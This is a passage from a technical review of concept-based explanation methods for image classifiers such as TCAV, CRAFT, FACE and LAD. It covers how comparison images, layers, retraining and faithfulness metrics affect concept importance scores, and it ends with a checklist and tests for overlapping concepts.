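| One vector, smooth, same mean as averaging | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| One vector, smooth, steeper | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Averaging helps a lot with the neutral image, but for the clear image it gives a score further from 1 and slightly more scatter than a single vector does. The 1/s rule assumes that the variance of each run stays the same when the groups get smaller, which is true only near zero. The steeper smooth score is the probability that the true derivative is positive, if every value was equally likely beforehand.

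In a test on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species, the smooth score with the same mean as averaging had the lowest variance, and the plain sign count had the highest. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the choice of scoring method mainly affects how far apart the scores are.

Neither method is ideal for comparing two overlapping concepts. For a whole class, Schnoor and colleagues divide each derivative by its own standard error before smoothing it, so a weak effect measured precisely can score as high as a strong one. It is safer to compare the two concepts' undivided derivatives, or their removal scores, and to report how much the gap between the concepts varies over repeated draws.

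### The images that stand for everything else

Adding random images reduces noise, but it can't correct a bad choice of comparison images. For vectors computed as a difference of averages, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the exact mean and covariance:

mean of v = m_c − m₀

covariance of v = Σ_c/n + Σ₀/N

Here m_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the activations for n concept images, and m₀ and Σ₀ are the same for N comparison images. If the analyst replaces random comparison photographs with photographs of other dogs, for example, m₀ changes and the vector shifts with it, however many images there are. An attack built to show how far this freedom could go manipulates a vector until the derivatives for chosen classes take the sign the attacker wants.

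The covariance formula also limits the 1/N rule, which treats the concept images as fixed. If both groups vary equally and there are 50 concept images, going from 50 to 500 random images reduces the total variance by only 45%, because the scatter from the concept images remains. Beyond a few hundred random images, adding concept images, such as pictures of floppy ears, would help more than adding random ones.

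For a gap between two concepts, the choice of m₀ may not matter at all. With a linear head and class weights q, the difference between the derivatives for two such vectors is

q · v₁ − q · v₂ = q · (m₁ − m₀) − q · (m₂ − m₀) = q · (m₁ − m₂)

The comparison images cancel out of the difference between the two concepts' derivatives, provided that both concepts use the same ones and the software doesn't rescale the vectors to length 1. However, the choice of comparison images can still change the TCAV scores. Suppose q · m₁ is 5 for floppy ears and q · m₂ is 3 for brown fur. If q · m₀ is 1, the derivatives are 4 and 2, and both concepts have a TCAV score of 1. If q · m₀ is 4, the derivatives are 1 and −1, and the scores are 1 and 0. The derivatives differ by 2 in both cases, but the TCAV scores differ only in the second.

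Nicolson and colleagues found the problem in a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. Classifiers for medical concepts were only 50 to 65% accurate when the comparison set was random skin photographs, and 60 to 75% accurate when it was photographs that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept. But with the labelled photographs, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to that of its opposite, "irregular vascular structures", than to that of any other concept. This did not happen with random photographs. The researchers suspect that the shared comparison set caused it, which fits the formula because both vectors contain the same −m₀.

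The TCAV scores looked much the same with either comparison set, but Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set gave meaningful scores for the medical concepts. A score can be stable even if the vector used to compute it doesn't represent the concept it's named after.

The bird photographs show a milder version of the problem. Some attributes are common in certain species, so a vector for such an attribute partly describes the species, and smoothing the score does not correct this. When Schnoor and colleagues compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, the share of images with a positive derivative could change considerably.

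### Other pictures of the same concept

The choice of concept images matters as much as the choice of comparison images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained one network, a ResNet18 that recognises places, with two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They trained one CAV per collection for each of 32 concepts that occur in both. The classifiers worked well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. (The AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random image with the concept above one without it.) Yet the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was less than 0.1. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

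This similarity is close to what unrelated vectors would have. In 512 dimensions, the number of channels in ResNet18's last layer, two random vectors typically have a similarity of about ±0.04. Classifiers can be accurate and still have quite different directions, as in the tests by Pahde and colleagues, and their sensitivity scores can then differ too because they depend on the direction. A fair baseline would be the similarity between two vectors trained on separate halves of the same collection, which would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise.

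Explanations of whole classes also changed with the concept dataset. A simple linear explanation of "hockey arena" relied on the grandstand, the goal, the ice rink and the scoreboard with ADE20k, but on "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. One likely cause is that concepts appear at very different rates in the two datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept images that resemble the network's training data.

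One study found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. All five of the main concepts for "bathroom", including "toilet" and "bathtub", were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. If one concept is harder to learn than another that overlaps it, the two can get different importance scores. If the network uses ears and fur equally but the vector for the ears is mostly noise, the ears will probably get the lower score.

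A concept's score can also depend on where the concept appears in its example pictures. TCAV's usual vector has separate weights for each position in the grid, so an analyst can plot the vector's length at each position. In the melanoma network, Nicolson and colleagues found that the vector for "dark borders" was concentrated at the top of the image. Flipping the example photographs at random made the classifier more accurate and gave significant TCAV scores in more layers, but it barely evened out the weights. Similarly, a vector for "floppy ears" trained on photographs with the dog in the centre could miss ears near the edge.

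Nicolson and colleagues also measured how a correlation in the network's training images can produce a false score. They trained networks on drawings of coloured and textured shapes. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't need the colour. When every combination was equally common, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored highly.

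### The choice of layer

An analyst who moves to another layer has to compute new vectors, and the scores may contradict the old ones. To measure this, Nicolson and colleagues take a CAV from each of two layers and test whether steps along them do the same thing to the network. If f is the part of the network between the layers, the consistency error is

error = ‖f(a₁ + v₁) − (a₂ + v₂)‖

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations in the earlier and the later layer. An error of zero means that the two steps have identical effects on everything downstream. Nicolson and colleagues proved that this can hold for every input only if f is linear apart from a part that repeats itself exactly along v₁. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. For "striped" in ResNet-50, the error was lower than for random vectors, so the two CAVs had something in common. But even the best later vector that an optimiser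 could find left some error.

The choice of layer can change scores a lot. Classifiers recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy in every layer of ResNet-50 that Nicolson and colleagues tested, but TCAV found no effect of stripes on "tiger" or "leopard" in the earlier layers and a positive effect in a late layer. In the melanoma network, a ruler counted towards malignancy in one layer and against it in another, although the classifiers for those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

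Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers disagree by giving each pair of concept and class an agreement score. The score is 1 if the significant TCAV scores from all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline, and 0 if they split evenly. For 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50, the average was 0.868, which corresponds to about 93% of layers on the same side. The layers split evenly for only 2% of pairs, but for 14%, at most three quarters of the layers agreed.

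A contradiction between the two layers' scores is only partly an artefact of the method. By the chain rule, a small step along v₁ in the earlier layer changes the logit exactly as much as a step along Jv₁ in the later layer, where J is the matrix of rates at which the later activations change with the earlier ones. If the later CAV pointed along Jv₁, the two derivatives would always have the same sign. When the signs differ, the two vectors therefore represent different changes, though both are labelled "striped". Each score may be correct for its own vector, but it is a mistake to treat them as two measurements of the same thing.

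### Does making the layers agree help?

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, propose a single vector for the whole network. They compress the CAVs from all layers to the same length, train a small network to bring the versions of each concept together, and merge them. They then translate the merged vector back into each layer and compute TCAV scores as usual. These are the results for "zebra" in two of their three networks, with the standard deviation across layers in brackets:

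| Network | Concept | Ordinary TCAV | GCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.699 (0.042) |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.503 (0.027) |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.463 (0.218) | 0.373 (0.019) |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 (0.145) | 0.600 (0.017) |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 (0.095) | 0.628 (0.031) |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484 (0.130) | 0.408 (0.021) |

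The variation between layers falls sharply because the merging step is trained to minimise it. A useless method that gave every concept a score of 0.5 in every layer would eliminate the variation entirely. Another term in the training keeps the merged vector close to the originals, which rules out such constant scores but doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. To show that, He and colleagues would need to test the method on a network whose use of each concept is known, such as one trained on FunnyBirds, and their main experiments don't include one.

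"Striped" and "zigzagged" make a good test case because both would highlight a zebra's coat. In GoogLeNet, merging with GCAV widens the gap in favour of stripes, which seems right. In MobileNetV2, zigzags score slightly higher both before and after merging. The ordinary scores vary so much between layers that readers would probably dismiss this small lead, but it looks more reliable in the merged scores. If the order is wrong, merging makes the error harder to notice.

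The evidence that GCAV resists tampering is stronger. He et al. altered the example images for "dotted" so that the concept would look important for zebras in one layer of GoogLeNet. In that layer, the TCAV score rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. The difference was smaller when averaged over all layers, with TCAV rising from 0.46 to 0.75 and GCAV from 0.37 to 0.53.

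### Retraining the network

Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so two runs produce two different networks. In *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) tested whether TCAV results stay consistent across such networks. They trained a small CNN five times to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second pieces of electrocardiograms. In each network, they tested three concepts (irregular timing, abnormal beats and the distance to a change of rhythm) at three depths, which gives nine results.

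All three concepts are related to the diagnosis. Jennah and colleagues therefore built the CAVs only from recordings without fibrillation, so that the vectors couldn't simply separate sick from healthy. With these CAVs, one of the first network's nine results reversed, one lost significance and one became significant. For each result, they also drew 200 new sets of examples and compared the scores with those of randomly labelled sets.

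After these precautions, eight of the nine results were significant in the first network. Four of those eight were significant with the opposite sign in at least two of the other networks. Jennah and colleagues count three results as replicated and two as inconclusive, but one of the three wasn't significant in the first network, so only two meet their own criterion. Both concern the earliest of the three depths.

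The 200 redraws all used the same network, so they couldn't have revealed the reversals between networks. These reversals don't prove that the first network's scores were wrong, because the five networks may use the concepts differently and still be equally accurate. A gap in importance between "floppy ears" and "brown fur" could be real in one beagle classifier and absent in another. Retraining tests whether a finding holds for the architecture and data in general, which matters to a researcher but perhaps not to someone checking the one network in use. The study covers one small network architecture and one set of 84 recordings, so its rate of reversals is little evidence of how often they occur in image classifiers.

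### Activations outside the usual range

A removal score depends on how the head responds to activations that no image may ever produce. For example, if a layer ending in a ReLU outputs (1, 2) and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6), projecting out the concept leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which the layer cannot output because a ReLU never gives a negative number. A linear head applies the same weights to this result, so the score still equals the concept's contribution along the concept vector. A head with further layers was not trained on such values, and its response may have little to do with the concept.

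Deletion tests can give overlapping concepts different scores if removing one concept leaves the activations within their normal range and removing the other doesn't. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider this problem serious enough to reject deletion tests altogether. They add that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may damage other concepts. Their evidence comes from explanations that score pixels or other input features. In one such study, researchers changed how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on a feature it shouldn't have used.

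Kumar and Ahuja don't measure how far concept deletion pushes activations out of range, and they only experiment on the last layer. If the head is linear there, unusual activations can't make the output erratic, so their objection is weakest in the only layer they test. It is stronger in earlier layers, where an analyst should at least check for impossible values.

### Do tests of faithfulness check the scores?

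Papers that introduce a concept-based method usually report that its explanations are faithful, but often this doesn't show whether the importance scores are correct. One common test uses a surrogate, a function meant to reproduce the network's output from the explanation. The surrogates for ICE and ConceptSHAP both rebuild the activations from the concepts and pass them to the network's real head. Kumar and Ahuja point out that neither surrogate uses the importance scores, so an explanation with entirely wrong scores would pass the test.

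Their alternative, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), only multiplies and adds:

estimated logit for class k = Σ over concepts r of (importance of r for k) × (amount of r)

The tests compare the resulting class probabilities with the network's own, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The tests were themselves checked on a ResNet-50 trained on 101 kinds of object, using an explanation that is perfect by construction, with the final layer's weight vectors as concepts and their lengths as importance scores. Parts of this explanation were then replaced with random numbers.

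| Explanation | Error with ICE's surrogate | Error with SURF |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Right concepts, random importance scores | 0 | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and scores | 0.882 | 0.883 |

With ICE's surrogate, random importance scores got a perfect rating. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did worse. It agreed with the network's top class for 9% of images when the explanation was perfect and for 98% when everything was random. This kind of accuracy would be a poor check even with a better surrogate, because SURF's formula, given random importance scores, picked the same top class as the network for 97.5% of images, although the remaining probabilities were badly wrong.

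Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to existing methods, with five concepts per class. On the same network, the error was 0.63 for ICE, 0.88 for CRAFT, 0.43 for MCD and 0.38 for HU-MCD. A sparse autoencoder, which is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few concepts at a time, had the lowest error, 0.20. They conclude that none of these methods is faithful.

SURF's evaluation is harsh on some of the methods. It multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance score to get the concept's contribution to the logit. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance and can't be negative, so they would generally fail to reproduce a logit even if they ranked the concepts perfectly. SURF also counts errors on all 101 classes, while most of the methods fit their concepts to images of one class. For two concepts on a beagle's head, the sanity check is more informative than the ranking of the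 methods. A published faithfulness result supports the gap between their scores only if swapping the two scores would have changed the result.

### Checks to run before believing a gap

The order below starts with checks that need little work and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Compute both scores in the same layer, for the same class and with the same procedure, and compare the concept maps before any rescaling, since a fainter map can be enough to explain a lower score.

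2. Replace TCAV scores with derivatives or removal scores, including their signs. A gap that disappears at this step came from counting signs.

3. Test each vector on new images and compare it with the vectors of related concepts. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking relations that ought to hold, for example that opposites aren't each other's closest match. If a vector fails, its score has no clear meaning, and neither does the gap.

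4. Redraw the concept images and the random images many times, each time with the same random images for both concepts, and record the gap itself. Separate error bars can be misleading here. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gap's standard deviation is only 0.13, compared with 0.42 for independent errors. For concepts from clustering or factorisation, repeat the extraction from new starting values and match up the results.

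5. Switch to another kind of comparison image and another source of concept images. If the gap changes sign, it depends on the pictures.

6. Measure the gap with another form of latent removal, look for activations outside the normal range, and subtract a shuffled change of the same size as a control. Input occlusion can't separate concepts with the same mask.

7. Repeat the comparison in the neighbouring layers. If they disagree, the claim should name the layer.

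8. Find images in which the concepts come apart, such as a white dog with floppy ears and a brown dog with pointed ones. Predict from the scores which logit will be higher, then run the network. Other differences between the photographs can interfere, so this takes many images or careful editing. It is also the only check on the list whose result doesn't depend on a concept vector.

9. Retrain the network from several random starting points if the claim is about the architecture or the training data. For a claim about one particular network, this step is unnecessary.

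## How common are overlapping concepts, and what do they say about the network?

Nobody appears to have counted how often two concepts highlight the same image region but get very different scores. Such a count would need the maps and scores of every pair of concepts in many images. With 25 concepts per class, a common choice, each image has 300 pairs. The count would also need a baseline, because masks on a coarse grid overlap by chance. Two masks that each cover 10 of the 49 positions at random have an average IoU of about 0.12. If both are placed at random within a dog that fills 20 positions, the average is about 0.34.

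Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, come closest to measuring overlap. They computed how much each pixel contributes to detecting a concept, and correlated these heatmaps between concepts. Most pairs were only weakly correlated. The correlation was 0.71 between "loop" and "curvature" in a network that reads handwritten digits, and −0.86 between "striped back" and "solid back" in a network that recognises bird species. The second correlation is negative because pixels that are evidence for one concept are evidence against the other. Both concepts therefore concern the same part of the bird, and heatmaps without signs would show them as overlapping. They plotted these correlations for six of their 112 bird concepts, and didn't compare them with differences in importance.

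### Counts of duplicate concepts

Other published figures show concepts that look like duplicates, whether or not their heatmaps overlap. Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. They leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently or whether ACE should have merged them into one "ocean" concept. The split may be partly because ACE uses k-means to divide the segments for every class into 25 clusters, even if the class has fewer distinct patterns. It discards rare and small clusters only afterwards.

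The ocean surfaces are a weak example of agreement between scores because TCAV scores ignore the size of each effect. The surfaces may also come from different image regions, since a patch of water is seldom both wavy and calm.

Yeh and colleagues had more duplicates. They deleted 17 of their 70 concept vectors, almost a quarter, for being too similar to another, although their training procedure already penalised similar vectors. The penalty was an average over all 2,415 pairs, so a few near-copies hardly affected it. They deleted the duplicates before computing importance scores, so nobody knows whether their scores would have been similar to those of the vectors they duplicated.

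Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 18 degrees apart and can still differ in importance. If one has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the class weights, the other's can be anywhere between −0.12 and 0.50.

In *TraNCE*, Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the largest set of counts. They replaced NMF with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses activations into a few numbers and rebuilds the activations from them, and used it to extract 32 concepts per class. Across nine classes and six CNNs, they counted 15 to 24 of the 32 concepts as "highly contrasting", with an average of 19. They describe the rest as duplicated, ambiguous or complex, but don't say how many were duplicates.

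Akpudo and colleagues identify contrasting concepts by their weights, which are averaged derivatives of the logit along each concept vector. Concepts count as contrasting if the standard deviation of these weights is above 0.5, a threshold the researchers chose themselves. The criterion doesn't compare vectors or heatmaps, so it can't identify overlapping concepts. Two identical vectors would have identical weights, so they would pass or fail together. The threshold also depends on the scale of the logits, which can differ between networks. The researchers call the analysis preliminary. Their table probably contains a copying error, since the rows for macaws and tiger cats are identical except for one count.

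*TraNCE* also introduces a metric called Coherence, which sounds as if it would detect conflicting concepts but has a different purpose. It compares the CNN's predictions with the predictions from the rebuilt activations. The calculation treats the two lists of predictions as signals and measures how strongly they are linearly related at each frequency:

Coherence = |G₁₂|² / (G₁₁ G₂₂)

Here G₁₁ and G₂₂ describe how much each list varies at a given frequency, and G₁₂ describes how much they vary together. The result is 1 if the relation is perfect, even if every rebuilt prediction is half as large as the original. Fidelity, an older metric, measures how close the two sets of predictions are in size. The paper's Faith score is the average of Coherence and Fidelity.

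None of these metrics compares one concept with another or uses the importance scores, so they share the weakness that Kumar and Ahuja found in ICE's surrogate. On ResNet50, all the concept-based methods that Akpudo and colleagues tested had a Coherence between 98.8% and 100%.

These counts make it likely that extraction methods often return several versions of what a person would call one concept. They don't show how often these versions get conflicting scores or why the versions exist. Three explanations are plausible, and each may be right for some pairs of concepts.

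### The network has several features for one object part

A dog's ear has a shape, a colour and a texture, all in the same place. These properties aren't equally useful for telling breeds apart, so it makes sense for a network to represent them separately and give them different weights. If it does, an accurate explanation should contain overlapping maps with different scores, and merging the concepts would hide the fact that the network treats them separately.

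An experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues supports part of this argument. They pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, which destroyed the object's overall shape. Inception-V3 still classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40% for over half of the classes, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Patches of zebra skin, for example, were enough for it to predict "zebra". For these classes, the network can use texture without the object's outline. The experiment didn't measure how much the outline contributes when it is present, so it doesn't show whether one matters more than the other.

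The lymph node slides that Pfau and colleagues used are closer to an example of overlapping concepts, because contrast and tissue structure occupy the same pixels and the network responded to changes in contrast alone. But they had created that shortcut on purpose. Concepts that an extraction method finds in an ordinary network, such as the two kinds of "grass" in the baseball photograph, usually have no such independent measurement.

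### The method splits one pattern arbitrarily

Many sets of concept vectors can rebuild the same activations. If A ≈ UW is a factorisation and R is any invertible matrix, then

UW = (UR)(R⁻¹W)

so the amounts UR and the vectors R⁻¹W give exactly the same reconstruction. NMF excludes the versions that contain negative numbers, but it can still leave a wide choice.

The two-channel beagle from earlier shows how this affects scores. The activation over the head is (2, 2), the average activation is (0.5, 0.5) and the class weights are (3, 0.1). Both of these bases are non-negative and rebuild the activations perfectly:

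| Concept vectors | Amounts on the head | Contributions to the logit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 0.05 | 30 |
| (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.14 and 0.41 | 2.8 |

In both cases the two concepts have identical heatmaps and their contributions add up to 1.55. The reconstruction gives no reason to choose a ratio of 30 rather than 2.8. On this view, the relative importance of the two concepts depends on the factorisation, and only their total contribution is a property of the network.

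Other images can determine which basis works. The basis of (3, 1) and (1, 3) works only if neither channel is more than three times as large as the other. A white dog with floppy ears might have the activation (2, 0), which would require a negative amount of the second concept. The more often two features occur separately in the images used for extraction, the fewer bases fit the activations. Extraction from a single class, as in ICE and CRAFT, makes the basis more ambiguous if nearly all the images in the class contain both features.

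Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, give an example from a real network. They add a second term to the NMF objective:

½‖A − UW‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UW))

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error, and the constant λ balances it against the second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities computed from the rebuilt activations are from the original ones. In a ResNet-34, the most important concept for "rabbit" was the head according to CRAFT and the fur on the body according to FACE. For the class "gray hair" in a second ResNet-34, CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features.

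These are averages over ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class and five runs:

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

The deletion score measures how quickly accuracy falls when the analyst removes concepts in order of importance, with higher scores meaning a faster fall. CRAFT and FACE have fairly similar reconstruction error and KL divergence, yet they rank different concepts as most important for a rabbit. This is good evidence that an importance ranking can depend on the basis.

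Bhusal and colleagues conclude instead that the network relies on FACE's concepts, because FACE has the higher deletion score. They also cite a proof that unlabelled data can't determine meaningful concepts without further assumptions, and argue that matching the network's predictions is a suitable assumption. The extra term excludes some bad bases. For the class "train" in another dataset, for instance, CRAFT's reconstruction preserved the correct prediction for only 40% of the images, compared with 100% for FACE. But the term doesn't favour either of the two bases for the beagle, because they give the same activations and therefore the same predictions.

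A high deletion score also doesn't show that a basis distinguishes overlapping concepts. In the beagle example, a basis containing "dog's head", with the vector (1, 1), rebuilds all the activations with one concept. Deleting that concept immediately reduces the logit to zero, so the deletion score would be excellent even though the basis doesn't distinguish ears from fur. A basis scores better when it concentrates importance in a few concepts, and FACE's importance scores were the most concentrated of the three methods.

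Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) changed the basis more directly in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*. In their method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a language model proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears". LAD then draws a small red circle at each grid position of an image and uses CLIP to measure how well the marked image fits each phrase. It uses the resulting similarity maps as the amounts U and learns only the concept vectors W. To explain a new image, it keeps the vectors and fits new amounts.

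For comparison, the researchers let ordinary NMF learn both U and W from the same activations. They used a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes:

| Basis | Same prediction after rebuilding | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| NMF | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The insertion score measures how quickly accuracy recovers when the analyst adds concepts to an empty activation in order of importance. Both bases preserved the predictions and did well on insertion, but the deletion score fell from 0.902 with LAD's basis to 0.507 with the NMF basis, which doesn't use the phrases. The network could evidently still classify many images after losing the top NMF concepts because the remaining ones contained enough evidence, whereas a few of LAD's concepts contained most of it. Since the network was the same, how importance is spread over concepts depends heavily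 on the method.

The experiment doesn't show that LAD's concepts are the right ones. Akash and colleagues argue that the phrases steer the method towards structure that matters to the classifier. Some of LAD's vectors may also resemble the average activation, which would make deleting them very damaging. One reason to suspect this is that LAD's reconstruction error barely changed, from 1.477 with 10 concepts to 1.543 with 50, whereas an ordinary factorisation should become more accurate with more concepts. The deletion score nevertheless rose from 0.860 to 0.953. The results also don't include a measure of how closely the NMF basis rebuilt the activations, and keeping the same top class is a lenient test of whether two reconstructions are equally good.

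### No single vector captures the concept

The first two explanations assume that a single direction, or a small set of directions, can describe a concept. But the activations for one concept may form several clusters, or a region with a curved boundary. An extraction method that can only return vectors would then describe different parts of these activations with different vectors. Two of these vectors could respond to the same image patch but align differently with the class weights, so a concept such as "fur" would have no single correct importance score.

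Crabbé and van der Schaar use a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows to illustrate the problem. Suppose the activations of the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A linear head can separate all four classes, but no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. The average activation is (0, 0) for both groups, so a pattern-based CAV for "striped" would be zero even though the network could distinguish striped from plain animals perfectly.

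Their solution is to represent a concept by a region. They train a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. This classifier recognised concepts substantially better than a linear one, especially in the later layers. The importance score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations lie inside the region. The table shows the correlation of both scores with the share of images in each class that contain the concept according to human labels:

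| Network's task | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The comparison shows that regions detect concepts well, but not that TCAR is a better measure of importance, because TCAR doesn't use the head. If every beagle in the test set has brown fur and floppy ears, and the regions are accurate, both concepts get a TCAR score of 1 whatever the class weights are, which removes the gap between their scores without explaining it.

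Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, studied how the vectors for one concept vary between images. They learned a separate vector for "car" from each photograph, rather than one from a whole dataset, by finding the channel weights whose concept map best matched the car's outline. They then clustered the resulting vectors. They did this for 19 categories of people, vehicles and animals, with 3,212 outlines in total, and added photographs of capybaras, which the networks had not seen in training.

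In networks that detect and locate objects, the vectors for "car" formed groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars. Image classifiers, including the CNNs MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, had only the near and mid-distance groups. Vectors for "person" grouped by activity, such as tennis or skiing. Vectors from different categories also overlapped. More than 20% of the vectors' nearest neighbours came from another category, and cars, trucks and buses were hard to separate in every network. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this partly to labelling errors and partly to the variety of vehicles that people call trucks.

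This makes it doubtful that one vector can represent "car" in these networks. However, each vector separates a car from the background of its own photograph, so a car on snow and a car on tarmac could get different vectors even if the network represents both cars in the same way. Mikriukov and colleagues treat this sensitivity to context as useful, but some of the groups may reflect backgrounds as a result. They also chose the cut-off for the "car" groups by hand. They didn't compute importance scores, so it is unknown whether the vector for near cars matters more to a prediction than the one for mid-distance cars.

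Akpudo and colleagues go further and conclude that a valid decomposition of activations must be non-linear, but their results give little support for this. On ResNet50, their autoencoder's Faith scores ranged from 98.9% to 99.1% across four classes, while those of CRAFT, a linear method, ranged from 98.7% to 99.3%.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

No published experiment seems to have tested the three explanations against each other on overlapping concepts. Three tests could, especially in combination. The table shows what each explanation predicts for "floppy ears" and "brown fur".

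| Test | Several features | Arbitrary split | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the ears or the fur in the image | The logit changes as the two scores predict | The scores predict the changes badly | The effect depends on the kind of image |
| Extract the concepts again | Both vectors and the gap return | The vectors and the gap change, but the total stays similar | More concepts produce ever finer divisions |
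| Remove the concepts separately and together | Both separate effects are stable across extractions | Only the joint effect is stable | A curved classifier still finds the concept afterwards |

The first test extends the earlier check, which used images where the concepts appear separately, to all four combinations of ear shape and colour. If replacing floppy ears with pointed ones lowers the "beagle" logit by about the same amount for both colours, and changing the colour has little effect, the network treats the two features differently. If the effect of the ears is large for close-ups and small for distant dogs, a single score for the concept is misleading. A generator such as FunnyBirds makes this test easier than editing photographs. To separate texture from shape, the analyst could fill the outline of one animal with the fur of another, but these pictures look unlike the training images,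 so the network's response to them may not reflect how it treats ordinary photographs.

These images also test the basis. With the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), the best non-negative fit to a white dog's activation of (2, 0) is 0.6 of the first and none of the second. That leaves 10% of the activation's squared length unexplained. If the residual grows when the features appear separately, that is a sign that the basis combined them wrongly.

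The second test repeats the extraction, as recommended earlier, but also varies the number of concepts, using for example 10, 25 and 50. Akpudo and colleagues state that NMF gives different vectors in every run, but they don't measure how much the vectors differ. *FACE* and LAD both start from a singular value decomposition of the activations. This makes the result easier to reproduce but can also hide how many other solutions are equally good.

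Studies that vary the number of concepts have so far measured only the explanation as a whole. Bhusal and colleagues tried 5 to 50 concepts and found that insertion and deletion scores rose until about 25 and then levelled off. The individual vectors can keep changing after an overall score levels off, so this result doesn't show that a particular pair of concepts is stable.

Too few concepts can also create overlap. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes a network that compares two collages, only one of which contains a truck. Removing the truck lowered the similarity the network computed, when it should have raised it, probably because the truck has wheels, windows and a chassis in common with a car. Using more concepts might separate wheels from trucks, but the paper notes that the right number is notoriously hard to choose.

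The claim that the network has several features requires vectors that stay the same across runs, but this stability isn't enough to establish it. PCA returns the same vectors every time, yet people find its concepts hard to recognise. Agreement between methods with different constraints would be more convincing than agreement between repeated runs of one method.

The third test compares removing two concepts separately with removing them together. With a linear head, deleting two coefficients together always changes the logit by the sum of the two separate changes, so the comparison is uninformative. Projecting out the concept vectors is more informative. In the beagle example, projecting out (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately lowers the logit by 1.5 and 0.05. For (3, 1) and (1, 3), the separate drops are 1.82 and 0.66, or 2.48 in total. Projecting out both vectors together lowers the logit by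 1.55 with either basis. If repeated extractions give a steady joint effect but different separate effects, the analyst should report the pair as one concept.

The analyst can check whether two vectors capture the whole concept by removing both from the activations and training a new classifier with a curved boundary on what remains. If the classifier can still distinguish floppy ears from pointed ones in new images, the network holds information about the ears that neither vector covers. The classifier needs a control with shuffled labels, and even if it succeeds, the head may not use the remaining information. To test that, the analyst would have to change the ears in the image again and see whether the logit still responds with both vectors removed.

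## Do conflicting scores reduce users' trust, and should they?

Few users can run such tests. They see two heatmaps over the beagle's head, one scored 0.9 and the other almost zero, and have to decide what to think of the network. Several experiments give some indication of how they might react, but none showed people two overlapping concepts with different scores. In *TraNCE*, Akpudo and colleagues link consistent explanations to users' trust, but their evidence comes from metrics computed without users.

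### Why the scores look like a contradiction

Two scores contradict each other only if they describe the same thing. A user who assumes the highlighted region is the concept will read the explanation as "the head is very important" and "the head is unimportant", and conclude that one of the scores is wrong.

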